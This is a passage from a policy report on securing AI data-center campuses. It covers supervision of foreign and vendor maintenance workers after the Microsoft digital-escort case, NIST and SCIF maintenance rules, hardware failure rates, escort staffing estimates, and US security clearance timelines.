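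An escort's chance of stopping a worker also depends on the action. Pulling a drive out of a rack takes a few seconds, so an alert escort can step in. Pressing a key is too quick to interrupt, so an escort who wants to prevent a bad command has to check it before the worker runs it.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented test of this argument involved remote workers. In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Cleared Americans called digital escorts supervised the engineers. The data was the most sensitive below the classified levels and included material that directly supports military operations. The department allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle it.

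Microsoft's engineers were spread around the world, so the company needed a way to satisfy that requirement. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft program manager who negotiated with federal officials, told ProPublica that the officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered this unworkable because the labor would have made the move too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using them around 2016, when it won federal approval to handle highly sensitive data.

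In a typical session, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on a repair, and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer briefly explained the job, such as a firewall update or a bug fix, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system.

This arrangement looks stronger than a physical escort on two of the three premises. The escort saw every command because each one arrived as text, and could stop any of them because nothing ran until the escort entered it. But escorts had trouble understanding the commands. One escort, who was still in the job and spoke anonymously, said that escorts trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious but "really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that if an engineer sent a script with a name like "fix_servers" that did something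 malicious, the escorts would have no idea.

ProPublica reported that Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, advertised for an escort in January 2025 at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The top of the advertised range was $28, according to ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*, the transcript of a 2026 podcast episode. The main requirement was an active Secret clearance, and particular technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have". The reporters found more than 100 current or former escorts through LinkedIn, and most had recently left the military. People leaving the military often already have clearances, so they can be hired quickly whether or not they know anything about cloud software.

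Escorts seem to have been held back by a lack of technical knowledge rather than by overwork. Insight Global's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China, or at most about one per escort per working day. Their total load was heavier, since that figure excludes sessions with engineers elsewhere, but more staff would not have helped an escort read unfamiliar code. The anonymous escort said the jobs varied too widely for anyone to learn them all, and that the training fell far short of closing the knowledge gap.

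Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems. It said escorts received training in protecting data and in the specific commands they used. It also cited an internal request review called Lockbox and automated code checks. Insight Global said it assessed the technical abilities of the people it hired. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the model, told ProPublica that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk.

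This is a serious reply, because an escort doesn't need to understand a command that someone else has properly checked. But Microsoft would not explain how Lockbox worked beyond saying that a US-based employee took part in the review, so it is hard to tell how much the review made up for the escorts' lack of skill. Erickson said an escort can't prevent a foreign developer from doing bad things but does provide "a recording and a witness". These help an investigator after an attack and may deter a cautious attacker, but they don't protect the system during the attack. The anonymous escort was sure that someone would eventually catch a malicious update but had no idea whether that would happen before it did damage.

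The account of escorts' daily work comes largely from one anonymous escort, and ProPublica found no proof that any supervised engineer had attacked the government. Still, the critics and the system's designers mostly agree that escorts might miss malicious code. Erickson thought so too, although he defended the arrangement and saw no extra threat from engineers abroad.

### What the Pentagon knew and what it found

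Federal officials were supposed to judge whether the arrangement was safe, but it's doubtful that they understood it. Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts in its security plans. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan from February 2025, which Microsoft had submitted to the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's information technology agency. The agency accepted the plan. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft had written that a screened operator would escort any unscreened personnel who needed access. Microsoft did not mention that some of the unscreened people were foreigners, that some worked in China, or that the escorts might come from a staffing company.

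A reader of that plan could easily have thought it meant American engineers whose paperwork was still pending. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said the practice had survived because nobody asked Microsoft exactly the right question. Microsoft had hired and paid the outside assessor, a company named Kratos, as the federal process allows. Kratos defended its impartiality but did not say whether its staff knew about the foreign engineers.

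In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department had sent Microsoft a letter of concern over a "breach of trust". He said the program was designed to comply with contracting rules but exposed the department to unacceptable risk. According to ProPublica, he also ordered a third-party audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security, including whether they had put anything in the code.

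The Pentagon has publicly condemned the risk but has neither confirmed nor ruled out actual harm. The department told the reporters behind the 2026 podcast that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything. An earlier review, of technology companies' use of foreign personnel in general, had finished by August 2025. It produced a list of possible actions, which the department would not describe.

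### The new contract rules and the ban

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department cloud support within days of the first report. Hegseth wrote at the time that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems. But in August his department told ProPublica that using escorted foreign engineers for infrastructure support might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country of origin, and that these engineers could view systems but not operate them.

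The contract rules issued in September 2025 follow that softer approach. They allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation*. Escorts must be technically qualified in the specific code, system or technology they give access to. Providers must also keep logs that identify the escort and the person escorted, including country of origin, and record the commands and changes to settings.

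The requirement for technical qualifications directly addresses the premise that had failed, but it wasn't new. ProPublica reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards for federal agencies, had long recommended technically qualified escorts for uncleared or foreign maintenance workers on government premises. It is unclear how strictly the department will apply the new requirement. An escort who fully understood a cloud engineer's work could presumably do much of it, and would expect to earn far more than $18 an hour. Crowley had rejected American maintenance staff because of that cost.

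Congress went further for four countries. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Section 1692 of the annual defense policy act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to Defense Department cloud systems. An engineer from one of these countries who dictates commands to an escort surely has at least indirect access, so the law rules out the old arrangement however skilled the escort is. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) says explicitly that supervision by a US citizen makes no difference.

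Summaries of the law differ on whom it covers. ProPublica describes a ban on people based in the four countries, while GovWin IQ describes a ban on their citizens and says it can extend to other designated adversaries. The difference would matter for a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Shanghai, so a company that employs either would need to consult the statute.

Some members of Congress had wanted a broader ban. According to MeriTalk, Senator Tom Cotton argued that foreign persons should never have access to the department's systems, even with a US citizen supervising. The heading of an amendment by Representative Elise Stefanik referred to people who were not citizens of the United States or allied countries. According to BSA (2025), a software industry group, the final section was narrower than earlier drafts and focused on core security concerns.

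Even a perfect escort can't prevent an engineer from later passing what he learned during a repair to an intelligence service, because he will have done nothing suspicious during the session. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Stefanik, 2025) also dealt with this harm, listing system configurations, network architecture, security controls and access logs among the technical details that a barred person must not receive. An engineer often has to know these details to do the repair.

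The law requires the secretary to brief the defense committees on security incidents, how well the controls work, and other matters by June 1, 2026, and then once a year for three years. These briefings could eventually provide the evidence on escorting that the public investigation has not provided.

### Applying the lessons to physical escorts

Much of the Microsoft case applies to an AI campus. If the example campus has to find 84 escorts quickly, the fastest hires will be people who already hold clearances, and few of them will know much about liquid cooling or high-voltage switchgear. If the owner insists on both a clearance and technical knowledge, the pool shrinks and wages rise. The general SCIF rule requires only the clearance, so the owner will be tempted to settle for that, as Microsoft's contractor did.

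A technician under escort can still memorize where the cameras are, which doors stick and what model of controller runs the pumps. The escort can limit this by choosing the route and covering some of the equipment, but a technician who has to repair a pump controller will learn which model it is.

Work done under a physical escort is harder to record. Microsoft's escorts entered the commands themselves, and the system could log each one, but in a data hall the worker usually holds the tool and the escort only watches. The center also restricts cameras and recording equipment in SCIFs, although a site can authorize them for official purposes. Without that authorization, the only record of a visit may be a log entry and the escort's memory.

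Other parts of the case apply less well. The worry about engineers in China was largely that Chinese authorities could compel them to cooperate, and that US investigators would have had trouble reaching them. A site in Indiana can search a vendor's technician at the door, and police can arrest her there. A foreign intelligence service might still recruit her, but it can't simply order her to help. A technician working by hand is also limited to one rack at a time, while a script can change many servers at once. That limit disappears if she connects a laptop to the network that controls power or cooling for the whole building.

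For painting, cleaning and most pipework, an attentive escort with no special training is probably enough, and can probably watch several workers at once. For work inside electrical panels, the escort needs some knowledge of the trade. For software updates, an escort adds little unless someone has examined the update before the technician arrives.

The owner can split these abilities between different people. Ordinary escorts could stay with the workers while a few cleared engineers approve software in advance and inspect opened panels before anyone closes them. Keeping four such engineers on duty alongside the 20 escorts would add about 17 people to the payroll. Finding them would be much easier than finding 84 escorts who are also engineers. But the four on duty could not inspect everything, so the security officer would have to decide which jobs may go ahead without them.

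## Maintenance by vendor technicians

Construction crews leave once they finish a building, but the machines inside keep failing as long as they run. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes how Google repairs its AI machines. Each machine has more than 100 parts that a technician can replace on site, any of which may be faulty. Someone has to open the machine and fix it in a hall that may by then hold classified data. After the example campus's 5,000 builders leave, the number of outsiders who still need to enter will depend largely on repairs.

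### Four kinds of work

| Work | Who normally does it | What they touch | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing servers and accelerators | The operator's technicians, or the maker's under warranty | Accelerators, memory, drives, network cards, cables | Inside the secure boundary, because the machines hold the data |
| Servicing cooling and power plant | Specialist contractors and equipment makers | Chillers, pumps, switchgear, batteries, generators | Mostly outside, if the design allows it; pipes and power units at the racks are inside |
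| Diagnosing faults with the maker's tools | The operator's technicians for routine faults, the maker's engineers for hard ones | Test programs, error logs, sometimes a laptop | The tests run inside; an engineer can read the results elsewhere if the logs may leave |
| Remote support | The maker's engineers, from their own offices | Logs, settings, firmware | Outside, over a connection that crosses the boundary |

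When monitoring software at Google detects errors on a machine, it takes the machine offline, and a set of tests runs for many hours. If the machine fails the tests, a diagnosis program identifies the part that is probably faulty and prescribes a repair. A technician makes the repair, and the tests run again. After a certain number of failed attempts, the case goes to expert technicians. Many faults need only a reseat, which means unplugging a part and plugging it back in.

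The person at the rack therefore often needs less expertise than whoever diagnoses the fault. This helps a secure site, because a cleared technician can learn to reseat a card fairly quickly, and software or an engineer who sees only the test results can make the diagnosis. Hard cases may still require an expert from the manufacturer to come in person.

Remote support can give an engineer access to more of a site's systems than a visit would. It often runs over a management network, which lets the engineer restart or reconfigure a machine even when its main software has crashed. IAPS lists these networks among the routes an attacker could use to take model weights out of a data center. Cooling, battery and generator controls have a similar weakness. An op-ed in CyberScoop pointed out that many of them now run on interconnected systems that allow remote access.

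### Rules for people, tools and connections

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants sites to use SCI-indoctrinated maintenance staff, but only "to the extent possible". The center doesn't say how hard a site must look for them, or how much it must pay, before it may call in an uncleared technician and an escort. A site would presumably satisfy the rule by showing that nobody with the right clearance knows the machine.

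The center is stricter about tools. Computerized diagnostic equipment and its software must stay under control within the SCIF, and staff must keep classified data from moving onto it from a classified system. The simplest way to comply is probably for the site to own a set of diagnostic laptops that never leave. A vendor technician who normally carries a laptop between customers then has to work with whatever version the site has. The security officer also controls the passwords that open the maintenance mode of office equipment. The center wrote that rule with copiers in mind, but a server's management console raises the same problem. Staff must sanitize or destroy any part that holds data before it leaves, so a failed drive will seldom go back to its maker.

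For unclassified telecommunications equipment that supports a SCIF, the center allows remote maintenance over an encrypted link from another SCIF or an adjacent controlled area, but an engineer at the manufacturer's headquarters is usually in neither place. The site must list every remote maintenance capability and the defenses against its misuse in the fixed facility checklist, which describes the SCIF to the accrediting official. The rules for building systems are less strict. The checklist must show whether cooling and power controls are inside the SCIF and identify their outside connections, but the center doesn't forbid those connections.

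More detailed rules come from SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. A site has to follow only the controls, and the optional additions called enhancements, that its agency or contract selects. FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, reproduces the maintenance controls in *Maintenance (MA)* and marks which ones cloud providers need at each of three levels.

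Control MA-3 requires the site to approve and monitor maintenance tools. Under its enhancements, staff also inspect the tools for unauthorized changes and check diagnostic media for malicious code. Staff must wipe or destroy any tool that contains the organization's information before it leaves the site, unless a designated official grants an exemption.

MA-4 covers what NIST calls nonlocal maintenance. According to the NIST discussion copied in *MA-4 Nonlocal Maintenance*, this includes work over an internal network, so the control also applies to a cleared engineer who logs in from the next building. The site must approve and monitor the work, authenticate the engineer strongly, keep records and close the connection when the work ends. At FedRAMP's strictest level, either the engineer must also work from a system about as secure as the one under repair, or staff must remove the component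 and wipe it before the remote session, then inspect and wipe it again before reconnecting it.

MA-5 covers people who maintain the information systems. NIST leaves cleaners and building engineers mainly to a separate control on physical access, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *MA-5 Maintenance Personnel* explains. The site keeps a list of authorized maintenance workers and appoints technically competent staff to supervise anyone who lacks the required authorization. One enhancement covers technicians who lack the access they need because they are uncleared or not US citizens. The site must give them a fully cleared and technically qualified escort. Before they start, it must also wipe the system's working memory and remove or disconnect its permanent storage. If it cannot do this, it must devise other safeguards.

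This preparation protects the site even when the escort misses something, because a machine with no data in it gives a technician little to steal. How much it disrupts operations depends on what counts as "the system". If the system is one server, staff can shut it down and pull its drives. If it is a whole training cluster, wiping the memory before repairing one loose cable could stop 50,000 accelerators. An owner would want to agree on the definition with the accrediting official before the first failure.

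Two other enhancements, written for classified systems, are stricter than the SCIF manual. They require maintenance workers to be US citizens and to hold clearances for the highest level and every compartment of information on the system. Read literally, they rule out an uncleared technician, even with an escort. A site might argue that a server no longer belongs to the classified system once staff have wiped and disconnected it, but an official might not agree. Under these enhancements, the electrician with permanent residence who was allowed to help build the hall could not service its computers. With an escort, she could still fix the lights above them, because the enhancement on work near a system requires authorization only for people without an escort.

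Foreign nationals with clearances may maintain classified systems only if the United States and allied governments jointly own and operate them, or if allied governments own and operate them alone. FedRAMP covers unclassified cloud services and doesn't require any of the enhancements for classified systems at any level. The agency that sponsors a classified hall would therefore have to decide whether to select those enhancements.

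*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar rules for commercial AI developers. Vendors would need a continuous escort in "Red Zones", the rooms where machines may hold or process protected information. The escort would need the draft's highest level of private vetting, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. The protected network would have no outside connections, so a manufacturer's engineer could not log in remotely. Someone would have to carry the logs out or bring the engineer in.

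### How often the machines fail

Most published failure figures count interruptions, meaning events that stop a training job. The best-known example, Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3, recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators. Automated systems handled nearly all of them with little human help, so the count is weak evidence of how many machines later needed a technician.

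More recent papers give similar or higher rates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators over 55 days, cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000. Meta's rate, scaled to that size, gives the same figure. Wen and colleagues cite 15 to 18 minutes. At one interruption every 15 to 30 minutes per 100,000 accelerators, the example campus's 400,000 would have between 192 and 384 interruptions a day.

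Even dependable parts can produce numbers like these. *MCCL* (2026) considers network links that each fail once in five years on average. With 100,000 of them, one would fail about every 26 minutes. But five years seems pessimistic, because Meta attributed only 35 of its interruptions to switches and cables, or about one per accelerator every 70 years.

*Leto* (2026) separates failures after which a job can resume on the same hardware from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 accelerators, it resolved 73%. If those percentages applied to the example campus, between 52 and 297 failures a day would need more than a restart. Some of these would need only a reset, which an operator can do from a keyboard. The number of machines taken out of service isn't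 a reliable count of hands-on repairs either, because operators sometimes exclude a machine as a precaution, as *From Detection to Recovery* notes.

Hardware failure rates are a better basis for estimating repairs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month and that many failures required vendor repair. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), the language model's developers cut the daily failure rate of their cluster of thousands of accelerators from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring faults. A daily rate of 0.1% is about 3% a month, within IBM's range.

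These percentages presumably refer to servers. If they referred to single accelerators, IBM's range would give the example campus 267 to 667 hardware failures a day, which is hard to reconcile with 192 to 384 interruptions from all causes.

### Repairs and escorts at the example campus

If the campus has 50,000 servers with eight accelerators each, between 33 and 83 servers fail each day at IBM's rates. This calculation assumes that each failure needs a technician. Some will need more than one visit. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) compares repairs of two network cards at a large cloud company. Reseating solved the problem 63.2% of the time for the company's own card and 38.8% for a vendor's card. If a second visit always finishes the job, repairs average 1.37 visits for the company's card and 1.61 for the vendor's.

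We assume each visit takes one hour in the low case and two in the other cases. For the ceiling, we assume that all 297 failures from the ByteDance comparison need a technician.

| | Low case | High case | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 2% of servers fail each month | 5% of servers fail each month | Every interruption that a restart doesn't fix |
| Repairs a day | 33 | 83 | 297 |
| Visits a day | 46 | 134 | 478 |
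| Technician hours a day | 46 | 269 | 957 |
| Technicians in the halls at any time | 2 | 12 | 40 |
| Escorts on the payroll, one per technician | 9 | 51 | 168 |

The last row uses the earlier formula for posts staffed around the clock. One escort per technician is a cautious ratio, but if the 12 technicians in the high case are spread over eight buildings, the site needs at least eight escorts on duty, or 34 on the payroll, whatever the ratio. Under the SL5 draft, the high case's payroll number could double to about 101 if the second authorized person had to stay beside each technician.

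The low and high cases are well below the 60 uncleared workers in the earlier escort example, but they cover only computers. Visits to pumps, valves and power equipment would add to them. Both cases also assume that the hardware is past its early failures. If a new building with 6,250 servers started at BlueLM's early rate of 2% a day, it would need 125 repairs a day, more than the whole campus would need in the high case. The owner should therefore try to get through the early failures before any classified data arrives.

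### Training cleared staff or clearing the vendor's

The most direct way to need fewer outsiders is to train cleared employees to repair the maker's equipment. In the high case, about 51 cleared technicians could do the work. This would require no additional clearances, because the 51 escorts, who also need clearances, would no longer be needed.

There is some evidence that owners can do this work well. In the comparison of network cards, the cloud company repaired its own card 37% faster on average than the vendor's, and its card had a swap rate of 2.9%, against 6.7% for the vendor's. It also fixed two causes of failure within six to ten weeks through its own firmware. But the company was evaluating its own product, and the two cards differed in ways other than who understood them. Few owners of a secure hall could design their own hardware.

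Better diagnostic software also reduces dependence on the manufacturer's experts. Wen and colleagues report that Google's diagnostic system reduced downtime by 18.3% on machines with graphics processors and by 16.1% on machines with Google's own chips. A secure site could import such software but would have trouble sending out its failure records to improve it. This difficulty matters most for new equipment, because collecting enough data to train a strong diagnostic model from scratch can take more than a year.

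Employees have to be trained again for each generation of machines, and the maker may refuse to honor the warranty if someone it hasn't certified opens a machine. It may also expect the failed part back before it sends a free replacement. Large buyers can negotiate certification for their own staff, a stock of spare parts on site and the right to keep failed drives, usually for a fee. The owner of 400,000 accelerators has some bargaining power, but perhaps not much while makers can sell everything they produce.

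Alternatively, the maker can supply a team of cleared technicians. This keeps the warranty simple, and the technicians stay in touch with colleagues who see the same faults elsewhere. The owner will probably pay for them even on days with little to repair, and a team that knows the common faults may still need a specialist for a rare one. If that specialist is uncleared or a foreign citizen, the site will again need escorts or, under the stricter NIST enhancements, can't let them work on the classified system at all.

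### Letting faulty machines wait

An owner with spare machines doesn't have to repair every fault immediately. Suppose technicians in the high case work only 40 daytime hours a week. A week's repairs take about 1,880 hours, so the campus needs 47 technicians on the day shift, or about six per building. If schedulers keep them close enough together for one escort to watch three, two escorts per building are enough. The campus then needs 16 escorts, compared with 51 for one-to-one escorting around the clock.

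The delay has a fairly small effect on capacity. If three days' failures go unrepaired over a weekend, about 250 servers, or 0.5% of the total, are out of service. Operators already tolerate longer waits. Even for the cloud company's own network card, the slowest tenth of repairs took about 188 hours (nearly eight days) or more.

Far more capacity is lost if one faulty server disables its whole rack. With 72 accelerators to a rack, 250 faults in different racks would take 18,000 accelerators out of use, or 4.5% of the campus. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used two and a half years of error records from Delta, a research supercomputer in Illinois, to estimate that larger systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity, or a quarter of that if the availability of accelerators rose to 99.9%. For the example campus, 5% to 20% means 20,000 to 80,000 spare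 accelerators. Buying that many just to avoid hiring escorts would be very expensive, though an owner may need many of them anyway to keep training jobs running.

Some machines may not be worth repairing. The BlueLM developers found that servers that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they excluded such servers before large training runs. A secure site could go further and retire a server after its second or third failure. It would lose some computing power but avoid repeated visits to the same rack.

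### Moving the plant outside, or using robots

If the chillers, main pumps, batteries and generators are in separate buildings, technicians can make many of their maintenance visits without entering the secure hall. The SL5 draft allows for this with "Black Zones", which have no network path to protected information and may be in the same facility as the Red Zones. Pipes and power cables still have to enter the hall, and with liquid cooling the pipes run to the racks, so some leaks and stuck valves will still occur inside the hall.

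Moving the plant outside makes theft harder but may make sabotage easier. Built In reports that operators often leave utility spaces unsecured or lightly monitored, although a single act of unauthorized maintenance there can cause failures across many racks. A technician who never comes near a server can shut down the hall by changing the temperature settings. The plant therefore needs its own locks, logs and checks on software changes, even if the people who service it don't need clearances.

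Robots could reduce the number of people who enter the hall, but current racks are suited to human hands. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what robotic repair requires, though for data centers in space, where technicians can't visit. It proposes packaging electronics as cartridges, with latches and enough clearance for a robot to pull them out, and dividing the cooling loops with valves so that a robot could replace one section. It allows 3 to 7.5 kilograms of maintenance hardware per kilowatt of power. Robots and their tools make up only about a fifth of this, and most of the rest is hardware that makes the equipment replaceable.

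Those are design allowances for machines that nobody has built. Weight matters less on the ground, but an owner would still have to either persuade server makers to redesign their products or pay for a custom line. The robots would also break down, and the manufacturer's technicians would then need access to a machine that can reach every rack.

### RAND's sealed inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building with little need for outside support. It would be used only for inference, which means running models, and developers would train those models elsewhere. The building would have fixed software and restricted physical access, and data would cross some internal boundaries through diodes, which let it flow in only one direction. RAND believes owners could build such centers now with proven technology.

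*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, describes a similar approach. The site would have few people and restrict which physical items may enter. It would also accept delays and intermittent service, so a broken server could wait for a scheduled visit. Keeping the software unchanged removes most of the routine updates that bring in a maker's engineers, in person or over a network.

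Hardware in a sealed hall still fails. If 2% to 5% of the remaining servers fail each month and nobody repairs them, the hall loses 11% to 26% of its servers in six months and 22% to 46% in a year. The owner would have to install many spares at the start or open the hall several times a year. Every replacement part also has to pass the restrictions on physical items, so the owner would want to screen and store a large stock in advance.

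Fixed software can also leave a newly discovered flaw in place until someone approves and installs a new version. Comer and Young favor custom, special-purpose equipment. Such equipment gives an attacker fewer features to exploit, but fewer technicians know how to repair it. RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would be poorly suited to training halls, where researchers change the code constantly and one failed server can stop thousands of others.

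## Getting and keeping a clearance

An owner who wants fewer escorts needs cleared technicians instead. In the example campus's high case, server repairs alone require about 51 of them. Suppose the operator offers one of these jobs to a man who has repaired servers for ten years but has never held a clearance. He is a US citizen and will work in the third building, which an intelligence agency sponsors as a SCIF, so he needs a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI. He can't start the process himself. In 2026, a first Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took about eight months on average.

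### Who can apply

The technician needs a sponsor with classified work for him to do, either a government agency or a company with a facility clearance. *DCSA Processing Times*, Jones's July 2026 guide on a job board for cleared workers, quotes the contractor rule that companies must limit their clearance requests to the minimum number of people they need and may not use them "to establish a cache of cleared employees". An operator that hopes to win a contract in June therefore can't clear 100 technicians for it in January.

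A private AI company that holds no classified information can't sponsor anyone for a clearance, however valuable its model weights are, because eligibility depends on a need for classified information. To get a facility clearance itself, the company needs an agency or a cleared contractor to bring it into classified work.

If the company then runs classified work in one hall, it can sponsor the people who need access for that contract. The electricians and researchers in its other seven buildings still don't qualify for clearances. The Department of Homeland Security also sponsors a small number of managers and security staff at private infrastructure companies so that it can share threat warnings with them. For everyone else, the company has to rely on private background checks.

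A company new to classified work also has to wait for its own clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most federal vetting, aims to clear 90% of companies within 14 days of receiving their paperwork and the rest within 30 days. These targets include the check for foreign ownership or influence. If DCSA finds a problem, it aims to have safeguards in place within 45 days on average. AI companies often have foreign investors, so some will probably need these safeguards.

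### From application to briefing

The operator's security officer opens the application, and the technician gives fingerprints and fills in a long questionnaire about his homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. According to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, applicants typically take three to ten days to complete the form and another two to five days if they have to correct it. DCSA officials told the auditors that they find errors in 5% of applications. The figure was 50% at the US Agency for International Development.

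When investigators send back an incomplete package, the case is delayed by an average of 12.5 days, according to Jones. A technician can avoid much of this delay by checking the dates and addresses on the form before submitting it.

DCSA performs about 95% of the government's background investigations, although some agencies, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, can do their own, according to GAO testimony to a House subcommittee (Czyz 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). Investigators check police, credit, school and employment records. They usually also interview applicants for a Top Secret clearance, along with neighbors, former supervisors and others who know them.

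The file then goes to an adjudicator, who decides whether to grant the clearance. DCSA makes 85% of these decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and criminal conduct, and consider how serious and recent a problem is. The technician can still be cleared despite an old bankruptcy, but he might be refused for lying about it. If officials intend to refuse him, they must give their reasons, which he can contest.

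Even a cleared worker can't enter the hall alone until the agency that sponsors the SCIF has approved and briefed him for SCI. Jones found no published figure for how long the SCI decision takes.

Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph. An examiner records the applicant's breathing, sweating and blood pressure while asking about espionage and, in the longer version, about crime and drugs. Scientists have serious doubts about this kind of screening. In 2003 a National Research Council panel worked through an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A polygraph set to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. The test can also lengthen the wait. *How long does it take to get a clearance* (ClearanceJobs, 2026) lists polygraph backlogs among the reasons cases run past the usual times.

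### How long it takes

DCSA gave new averages for first-time applicants from industry at a September 2026 meeting with contractors, which ClearanceJobs reported.

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

If the technician's case opens on February 1 and takes the average time, investigators finish on May 29 and he gets his clearance on October 2. More than half of the wait comes after the investigation, though an employer who hears in May that it is complete might expect him within a week or two.

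Other official figures from the past year are much lower. The main source is the Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee changes to federal vetting. The whole-government figures below come from its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for early 2026, and the investigation figures from the next edition.

| Whose cases | Which cases | What is timed | Period | Top Secret | Secret |
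|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | All | Whole process | Reported September 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole executive branch | Fastest 90% | Whole process | October–December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |
| Everyone DCSA investigates | Fastest 90% | Investigation only | April–June 2026 | 60 days | 40 days |

So an official could truthfully say that a Top Secret clearance takes 60, 205 or 243 days. The 60-day figure leaves out adjudication, which is now the longest stage for industry, and includes people vetted for sensitive public jobs that involve no classified information.

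Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases can also lower the average considerably. If the 205-day and 243-day figures described the same applicants, the slowest tenth would have to average about 585 days to explain the gap. That is plausible for people with relatives abroad or disputed debts. The same calculation for Secret clearances gives an average of more than 1,100 days, which is hard to believe, so something else must explain part of that gap. Industry cases may take longer, since the whole-government figure includes large numbers of military recruits, many of them too young to have much history to check. Processing may also have slowed between the two periods.

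GAO found that, starting in fiscal year 2020, DCSA understated how long clearances took because it miscalculated the average time for the fastest 90% of cases. It should have dropped the slowest tenth of cases once and averaged the rest, but it also dropped the slowest tenth separately at each stage. This left cases that were delayed in adjudication, for example, out of the adjudication average. The error affected 95% of clearances across the government and made every stage look shorter than it was. DCSA corrected the method for data from October 2024 onward, so some of the apparent slowdown since then may come from the correction.

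GAO also checked 42 statistics on processing times from seven agencies and found 36 of them (86%) inaccurate. The agencies weren't chosen as a representative sample, so that rate can't be generalized to the whole government. More recently, Jones noticed that the council first published 104 days for Secret clearances in late 2025 and then changed the figure to 92 without explanation.

The operator should probably plan on 243 days for the technician's clearance, plus time for SCI approval and any polygraph. The 243-day figure covers every stage of all industry cases, but it is an average, and DCSA hasn't published how widely individual cases vary. The government is far from meeting its goals of 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret.

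### The backlog since January 2025

Processing times depend heavily on how many investigations DCSA has open. By the end of 2025 it had about 117,000. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* describes this as a 56% drop since the January inauguration, which implies a starting number of about 266,000. The count fell to a low of 98,000 in January 2026 and was 100,696 at the end of March. The agency was then aiming for 80,000 by the end of September.

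The number of open cases at DCSA then rose by half, to more than 152,000 in the April–June quarter, according to the later edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The council gives two causes. One is investigations that arise from monitoring people who already hold clearances or other positions of trust. These cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter, about a third of the increase. The other cause, a surge of requests from the military and other agencies, presumably accounts for most of the rest. DCSA told contractors that demand for first-time investigations, including from industry, had been high since February.

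The council adds that investigations kept getting faster despite the larger backlog. But average processing times include only finished cases, so the backlog's effect on the technician's wait may not appear in the figures for several months. A case that joined the longer line in June won't affect the average until someone closes it, perhaps in the autumn.

### What the wait costs

DCSA charges agencies a standard price for each investigation. Around 2020, a Top Secret investigation cost roughly $5,500 and a Secret one a little over $400; current prices will be somewhat different. Top Secret investigations cost more because of the interviews, which take far more of an investigator's time than record checks. Defense contractors usually pay neither price, because the Defense Department pays for their employees' investigations.

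The eight-month wait costs the employer much more than the investigation. Suppose the technician costs $150,000 a year in wages, benefits and overhead. If the operator puts him on the payroll when his case opens and has no work for him in the meantime, it spends about $100,000 before he repairs his first classified server, around 18 times the price of the investigation. Many employers avoid this by making the job offer conditional on the clearance, but a good technician may take another job while he waits.

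An owner who hires steadily will always have people waiting. Their number equals the number of new clearances a year multiplied by the days each one takes, divided by 365. For 300 new Top Secret holders a year:

| Time for each clearance | People waiting at any time | Yearly cost if all are idle |
|---|---|---|
| 243 days, the industry average | 200 | $30 million |
| 205 days, the fastest 90% across government | 168 | $25 million |
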